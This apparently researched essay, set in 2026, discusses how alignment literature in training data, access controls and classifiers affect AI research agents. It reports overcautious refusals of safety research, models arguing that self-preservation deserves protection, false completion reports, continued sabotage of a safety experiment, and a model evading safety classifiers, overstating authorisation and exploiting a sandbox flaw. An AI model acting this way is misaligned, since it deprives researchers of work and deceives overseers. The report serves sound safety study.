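### Does the effect reach realistic tasks?

Choosing between two written options is very different from doing research with tools. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger and more realistic test of the same idea. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents showing aligned AI systems, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy got the same number of documents about misaligned systems, and a third got neither set. The researchers then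 trained all three copies in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

As expected, the model trained on text about aligned systems did best on the questions by Tice and colleagues, and the one trained on text about misaligned systems did worst. Compared with the original study, the differences were smaller and all three models chose the aligned action far more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

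The pattern did not hold on more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven chat evaluations, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations likely to provoke deception. On five of the seven, the model trained on documents about aligned AI and the model trained on documents about misaligned AI scored about the same. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, while the other did better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. On every chat evaluation, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set of documents. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

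OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures of any kind may make them more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. That would fit the odd result that the model trained on bad examples ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. If the explanation is right, removing all texts about misalignment might do some harm. But OpenAI offers it only as a hypothesis, and the models might also have behaved better because the documents made them more likely to notice that they were being tested.

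The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI found a weaker version of the same effect on those questions. OpenAI also found evidence that the effect does not extend to conversation or agentic work, at least with these documents and this amount of text. It did not train a model on filtered data, so it did not test removal. Still, if adding several hundred million tokens of stories about misaligned AI had no clear effect on how a model behaved as an agent, removing the much more varied stories already in the corpus would probably not change its behaviour much either. This inference is weaker because OpenAI added its documents after pretraining rather than during it.

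Training on documents that discuss the written specification of how a model should behave may work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents of this kind between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, and report that this substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification their documents discussed. OpenAI used fictional scenarios and no alignment fine-tuning, and either difference could explain why its results were worse.

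### Confining misalignment to a marked mode

O'Brien hoped that a developer could keep the information about misaligned AI in the training data and teach the model that it describes somebody else. One way to do this is to attach a special token to the texts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists earlier work along these lines, including *Safety Pretraining*, which tagged harmful web text. Developers could use those tags to steer what a model writes. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes marking dual-use knowledge in a similar way.

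In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tested a version of this idea on Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters. Most of the team work at Geodesic Research, the safety organisation that also led *Alignment Pretraining*. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary to stand for a quarantine mode. Because the token was new, it had no earlier associations, and a developer could block the model from writing it to put itself into that mode.

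The researchers then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of its earlier pretraining text. The documents showed AI systems in quarantine mode giving risky advice, deceiving people or helping malicious users. Each document explained that the mode caused this behavior so that researchers could study the system's failures, and that the system would behave normally outside it.

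The researchers first trained the model on ordinary conversation, then fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice. Fine-tuning on such narrow material often makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. During this fine-tuning, the system prompt included a token indicating that the model was in quarantine mode. The researchers then tested whether the model would still misbehave without the token.

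Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but none of the explanatory documents. Averaged over six tests of broader misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model still picked up harmless habits from the same fine-tuning examples, such as answering in German, so it had not simply ignored everything it learned in the mode.

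Ordinary words could also trigger the risky behavior, though. When the system prompt described the assistant as being in "quarantine mode", without the special token, the rate of risky advice rose from 21% to 51%, slightly worse than the comparison model with no explanatory documents. Calling it "sandbox mode" or "simulation mode" also raised the rate, to 38% and 43%. This is a particular problem for an alignment research agent, because its work routinely involves sandboxes and simulations.

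The method was also hard to tune. It did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and in a 550-billion-parameter one it reduced broad misalignment but not risky advice. Performance was best with about 300 million tokens of documents, and with 1.8 billion, the rate of risky advice rose to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models are bad at learning conditions and denials from text, so a model trained on too many of these documents may retain the bad behaviour but not the fact that it belongs in quarantine. If that is right, the problem may extend to real alignment papers, which often describe a model's misbehaviour at length and mention only briefly that researchers deliberately provoked it.

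Training on documents that described a harmless quarantine mode also helped somewhat. In some documents, the mode made the assistant connect everything to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, and in others it changed nothing. On average, training on these documents lowered the rate of risky advice by about 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by about 13. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a marked mode at all, whatever the documents say about misalignment.

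Inoculation prompting is a simpler method in which the developer tells the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, then drops this instruction afterwards. In these experiments, it reduced risky advice more than the special token did and reduced broader misalignment by about as much. The token did better in one experiment with reinforcement learning, where every run with the full mixture of documents kept misalignment near zero outside the mode, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better again.

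These results are only indirect evidence about labelling alignment research. The researchers wrote new documents and then trained the model to misbehave. They did not attach the token to existing alignment papers and test whether the model retained the information without adopting the behaviour. The results suggest that a label can influence which behaviour a model adopts, but do not justify relying on one.

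### Removing only the details of tests

Cam Tice has since argued for a much narrower filter than the one he tested. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (2026), he suggests that developers of models that could be dangerous should remove text describing particular training environments, tests or oversight methods from the pretraining corpus. He worries about "metagaming", in which a model reasons about the training or testing process instead of just doing the task. As an example, he cites Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions might affect its future behaviour through training.

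Tice is confident that the filter would be somewhat useful, but says his reasons rest heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. An earlier paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, recommends adding good examples over removing bad ones, but says developers might still want to filter out detailed discussions of how they monitor a model's written reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that a developer could do this. Researchers at Geodesic and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, pretrained models with and without text about subverting oversight and defending against subversion. Filtering out this text greatly reduced the models' knowledge of these subjects but preserved their general machine-learning knowledge. This is encouraging because the experiment tested alignment knowledge itself rather than a stand-in such as medicine. It did not show that the filtered models are safer or can still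 design a good monitor.

A narrow filter would also have to separate one part of a paper from another, so even a classifier that reliably recognised alignment papers would not be enough. A paper that introduces a new test usually explains why the test is needed, how to interpret the results and what the questions look like. An agent that designs tests would benefit from all three, but only the last is the kind of detail Tice wants to remove.

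### Four policies

The options differ in how much they would hinder alignment research and in how well researchers have tested them. The table can only estimate the hindrance, because none of these studies gave its models a research task.

**Policies for alignment texts in pretraining data**

| Policy | Likely cost to alignment research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | None | The unfiltered model in *Alignment Pretraining* chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, which is close to guessing |
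| Remove everything | High for a research agent unless later training restores the knowledge | A much broader filter lowered that figure to 31%, and nobody seems to have tested the full staged plan |
| Remove only details of tests and oversight | Low for most projects, higher for designing tests and monitors | Conceptual arguments, and one experiment in which filtering reduced the knowledge |
| Keep, but label or counterbalance | Low, with a small loss in general ability | Good examples lowered the figure to 9%, but OpenAI found no clear benefit in agents, and the special token leaked |

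For an agent that will do alignment research, removing all alignment research from the training data looks like the worst choice. It takes away much of what the agent needs, and one reason for it, that the texts make models misaligned, has only weak support outside multiple-choice tests. Millidge's other reason, that a model should not know how people plan to catch it, is stronger, but a narrower filter would address most of that concern. His staged plan would make more sense for a company that already trains a filtered model for other purposes and wants to turn a copy into a research agent. A removable module could serve the same purpose without a second stage of training, if developers can make modules survive assistant training.

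If a model will never work on alignment, removing the alignment literature from its training data would barely hinder alignment research, though its users would lose a well-informed source on AI risk. O'Brien's objection is stronger for such a model than the argument about differential benefit.

Adding good examples takes few resources and is compatible with any of the other policies, so a developer could reasonably do it even though the benefit may not extend to agentic work. Labelling is harder to recommend for now, because ordinary words easily undid the label's effect in the 120-billion-parameter model.

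On this evidence, the most sensible policy for a research agent is to train it on the general alignment literature but leave out details of the tests and monitors that the developer will use on it. Many of these details are in internal documents, which the developer can leave out of the corpus. Others are public because outside researchers need to know how a test works to check its results. The developer can exclude published tests from training without asking anyone to keep them secret, but an agent with a search tool could still find and read them while working.

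## Can the line be drawn at the point of use instead?

A developer can also let the model learn everything and control who may use that knowledge. Besides refusal training, the developer can run classifiers that block certain requests or answers. It can also vet customers beforehand, finding out who they are and what they want the model for, and then decide how strict the other controls should be.

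Anthropic describes such an arrangement in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5. For computer security, a probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second language model to review. If the classifiers flag a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers it and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the model in their own software get a refusal that includes the category of the problem, unless they have chosen the same fallback.

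The weakness of drawing the line at the point of use is that the knowledge is still in the model's parameters. Anthropic judged that jailbreaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. It also thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Someone who stole a properly filtered model would get much less.

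The controls also work only where somebody has switched them on. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After running tests on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. But alignment research agents run inside the company, where staff often have good reasons to turn safeguards off.

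Drawing the line at the point of use lets a company consider who is asking and why. It can let a program's maintainers test an attack on it and refuse a stranger who asks for the same thing, whereas a data filter applies equally to everyone. Mistakes are also easier to correct. Anthropic announced a change to one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of release, but a developer who regrets a data filter has to retrain the model.

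### One model, several levels of access

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it says have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month with its own tiers. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for computer security. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes that level as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

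**Levels of access to dual-use abilities, August and September 2026**

| Model | Who can use it | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Everyone | Looks for flaws in source code, but blocks other high-risk tasks in security and biology |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations | Same weights, with looser safeguards in the approved field |
| GPT-6 Astra, general release | ChatGPT subscribers and developers | Reviews and patches code, but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack |
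| GPT-6 Astra, advanced security work | A small group of testers, then approved defenders | More advanced security tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Works without its system-level security guardrails |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Approved defenders | Checks whether attacks work and does advanced research on flaws |

The description of Astra's general release comes from Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI presented the two tiers of Daybreak, its access programme for people who defend computer systems, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Besides vetting these customers, OpenAI combines the more permissive tools with stronger verification, limits on the scope of the work, and closer oversight.

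This caution hinders people doing legitimate work. Many cyber defenders were getting a lot of refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless security work, although they raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design go to the weaker Claude Opus 5 instead, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology research until vetted access is available.

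Letting the model judge a user's purpose from the conversation would take less effort than vetting users. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers some evidence of how models respond to a stated purpose. In a setting called Distress Rig, Claude Opus refused 17% of the time when the user gave no reason for the experiment and 51% when the user said it was not for research. For Kimi, the figures were 13% and 55%. GPT, Gemini and Grok refused no more than 10% of the time in either case. Saying that the work might inform research made little difference to Claude, which tended to assume this already.

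So a stated purpose can change the answer a great deal, but a malicious user can simply leave theirs out. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A person therefore needs to check identity and purpose outside the conversation, where they can look at an employment record or a research plan.

### An attempt to train the ability down

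Anthropic has also tried to weaken one dangerous ability without filtering out a whole subject or relying only on access controls. While training Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities more than its other abilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the model's cyber abilities are less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had kept on limited release.

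That comparison proves little, since Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview in general. A comparison with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, is more informative. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Anthropic's results as showing that the two models had similar cyber ability, although Opus 4.7 was more capable overall. The experiment may have held cyber ability back while everything else improved, or the other improvements may have had little to do with security. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a second copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the intervention.

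Anthropic did not rely on the experiment. It released Opus 4.7 with a verification programme for security professionals and classifiers that block high-risk security requests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber abilities of any models the company has released. If Anthropic used the same technique on them, it did not stop those abilities from rising.

### Limits on help with AI research

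Fable 5 also has a safeguard against "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Anthropic says it worries that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The classifiers are supposed to target a narrow set of tasks, such as building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

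In the first version, users would not have known when the safeguard was active. Mowshowitz quotes the original wording in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, though Anthropic has since replaced it. The company planned to make the model less effective by changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activations, or applying a small amount of extra training. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

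Researchers were furious about the policy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling", and reports fears that it would hinder academic research. According to Fortune (2026), the critics' basic complaint was that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. Anthropic then made the safeguard visible, so flagged requests fall back openly to an Opus model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

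Hidden limits would have been especially bad for alignment research, because researchers increasingly use such models to run their experiments. Suppose a Fable agent tries ten ways to make a small model more honest and all of them fail. The researcher wouldn't know whether the methods were bad or Anthropic had quietly made the agent worse at training models. A visible fallback at least lets the researcher discard the affected runs.

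The visible version still interferes with some safety research. Kyle O'Brien, who runs large training experiments at Geodesic Research, wrote in an online comment that he had begun to run into Fable's guardrails in his safety work. They had not interfered when he used the model to start and monitor training runs, but they flagged ambitious attempts to optimise infrastructure, especially the analysis of GPU profiling traces. These traces record the operations a processor carried out, how long each took and when the processor sat idle. O'Brien did not yet know how much the switch to Opus would hurt, but said this was the first case in which such guardrails might materially affect his research.

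This is one researcher's brief account, but it closely fits Anthropic's description. Training infrastructure is on the list of targets, so the classifier was probably working as intended, even though the task's purpose was safety.

The 0.03% estimate does not rule out a serious effect on a small field. It amounts to 300 flagged requests in every million. If teams that pretrain models for safety research sent 50 of those million requests, the classifier could flag all 50 and the estimate would still be correct.

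### The same request, two kinds of research

O'Brien's case shows why a classifier has trouble telling alignment research from capability research. *Alignment Pretraining* covers only four models, one of each kind, because of computing costs. If someone used the profiling traces to cut training time by a fifth, the same budget would pay for five models. The researchers could then train one kind twice and begin to see how much the scores vary by chance. A company building a more powerful model would also save a fifth of its training time, and its trace and request could be identical to the researchers'.

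How many legitimate requests a company blocks therefore depends on how it defines capability research. Anthropic's examples define it by activity. This suits a classifier, which can recognise a profiling trace from the text alone, but it catches everyone who does that activity. A definition by purpose would not block O'Brien, but the company would have to find out his purpose. A definition by effect, based on how much the work would speed up the most advanced developers, would be closest to Anthropic's actual worry. But nobody can reliably judge that effect for a single request, and a result meant for safety can turn out to have other uses.

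A company could combine these definitions by blocking certain activities for unknown users, as Anthropic does, and making exceptions for teams that have explained their project and the size of the models they train. Helping a team train a 7-billion-parameter research model faster is less worrying than giving the same help to a company with a hundred thousand processors, although the technique may also work for larger models.

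The two verification programmes that Anthropic names in the Fable 5.1 system card cover the life sciences and computer security, not alignment research. A programme for alignment research would favour organisations that can afford to look trustworthy. In another comment, O'Brien wondered whether outside groups should invest in professional security certification to improve their chances of access to closed models, and how they could come to be seen as trustworthy at all. Anthropic's own alignment researchers don't have this problem, so strict limits would tend to shift alignment research towards the companies whose models need checking.

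### When the model declines safety research

A model may itself refuse alignment work, even when no classifier blocks it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the user and the results of the assistant's actions. The assistant had to change, improve or monitor the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes itself.

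The researchers looked for sabotage and found no confirmed case, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

The research goal affected refusals most. The two models refused far more often when the aim was to make a model less likely to preserve itself or to report its users to outside authorities by mistake than when it was to improve mathematics scores or fix coding errors. Whether the experiment would change the assistant itself made no difference overall. Sometimes the models argued that self-preservation was valid and worth protecting. In other cases they objected to taking part in their own training or said that changes to production models needed human approval.

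The models refused to help with safety research more often than with capability research, which is the reverse of what a developer would want. However, the researchers chose the safety goals after seeing earlier versions of these models react oddly to them, so the refusal rates don't apply to safety research in general. The simulated user was also instructed to look for misalignment, and sometimes turned a harmless task into a dubious one. In one case, it turned a mathematics project into one on doing pupils' homework for them.

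Refusals are harder to notice when a model works unattended. In the autonomous version of the test, both Claude models often used the tool for reporting completion without having attempted the task. In some runs, they started work after two or three automatic reminders. An unattended alignment project could lose many experiments this way unless it includes a check that each one was run.

Souly and colleagues also ran into two refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception. It also declined to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. It agreed after a researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, but the preview of Opus 4.5 still refused.

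Later models seem to do better. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card. Mythos 5 never completely refused to help with safety research. It partially refused in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% for Mythos Preview, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's own test of single requests for help with safety-related code, Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier Claude model. Fable 5 did only slightly worse, so its extra safeguards added little obstruction to such requests. But single coding requests are probably too simple to reveal the problem O'Brien ran into.

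*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* is also encouraging. It sorts its settings by how much a refusal would hinder safety research. In the two settings where the hindrance was judged to be high, only Kimi refused, and it did so less than 1% of the time.

A model that refuses less often can still be an unreliable research assistant. AISI also tested whether the models would continue compromising a safety experiment when given records in which they appeared to have already begun. Mythos 5 actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 1% or 2% for the other three. AISI cautions that models may never meet such a situation in real use. Still, a researcher who gets a refusal knows the work has not been done, but may mistake a sabotaged experiment for a finished one.

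### A filtered model and a folder of papers

Filtering and access control can also work together. Suppose a company trains a research model on the general alignment literature but leaves out papers on attacking AI models. A vetted team of six wants to use the model to improve a monitor that detects jailbreaks. The team picks twelve papers on the kinds of attack the monitor tends to miss, and a colleague outside the team approves the list. The system puts those papers in the model's prompt for this project only. The model, which has no open internet access, reads the papers, writes test cases, runs them against the monitor and suggests improvements. When the project ends, the company removes the papers and any notes the model made.

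The team can expect the agent to make good use of the papers, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did with abstracts. The knowledge also stays where the team needs it, so another copy of the model working on interpretability at the same time has no information about these attacks. Fine-tuning the model on the papers would have put their contents into its parameters permanently, and a removable module such as GRAM's would have given access to the whole subject rather than twelve papers. If the company later distrusts one of the six people or one of the papers, it can withdraw access the same day.

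The agent loses breadth. A researcher who has read widely may notice that a new attack resembles an old one from a neighbouring field, but this agent knows only what the team thought to include, and it can't ask for a paper it has never heard of. Silva's count of AI safety papers implies about 467 that involve designing attacks. At roughly 15,000 tokens each, they would total about 7 million tokens, too many to include in every prompt. The team could let the agent search an approved library instead, but then the agent would be choosing what to learn, and a human would have to review those choices.

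Attack papers are also risky to read. Many include prompts that worked, and one of them might work on the agent. The system should therefore mark the papers as material to study and give the agent no permissions that a successful attack could abuse.

The arrangement depends on good records. The company should log who asked for the papers, for what project, who approved the request, and which versions the agent received. It should also log which model and safeguards were in use, and every refusal or fallback to a weaker model, so that people can tell a failed idea from a blocked request. The most important records are of what leaves the project: each file the agent writes, each message it sends to another agent, and each model it trains. A two-page summary of the twelve papers, left in a shared folder, would undo much of the separation.

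The log should record the agent's actions as well as its written reasoning. Campus Technology describes Astra as harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In an outside test, the same model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. An agent in this project should therefore be unable to edit the log or open other teams' folders of papers.

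Such a log would contain the attack papers and everything the agent worked out from them. The company would have to restrict who can read it, and keep it out of the next model's training data.
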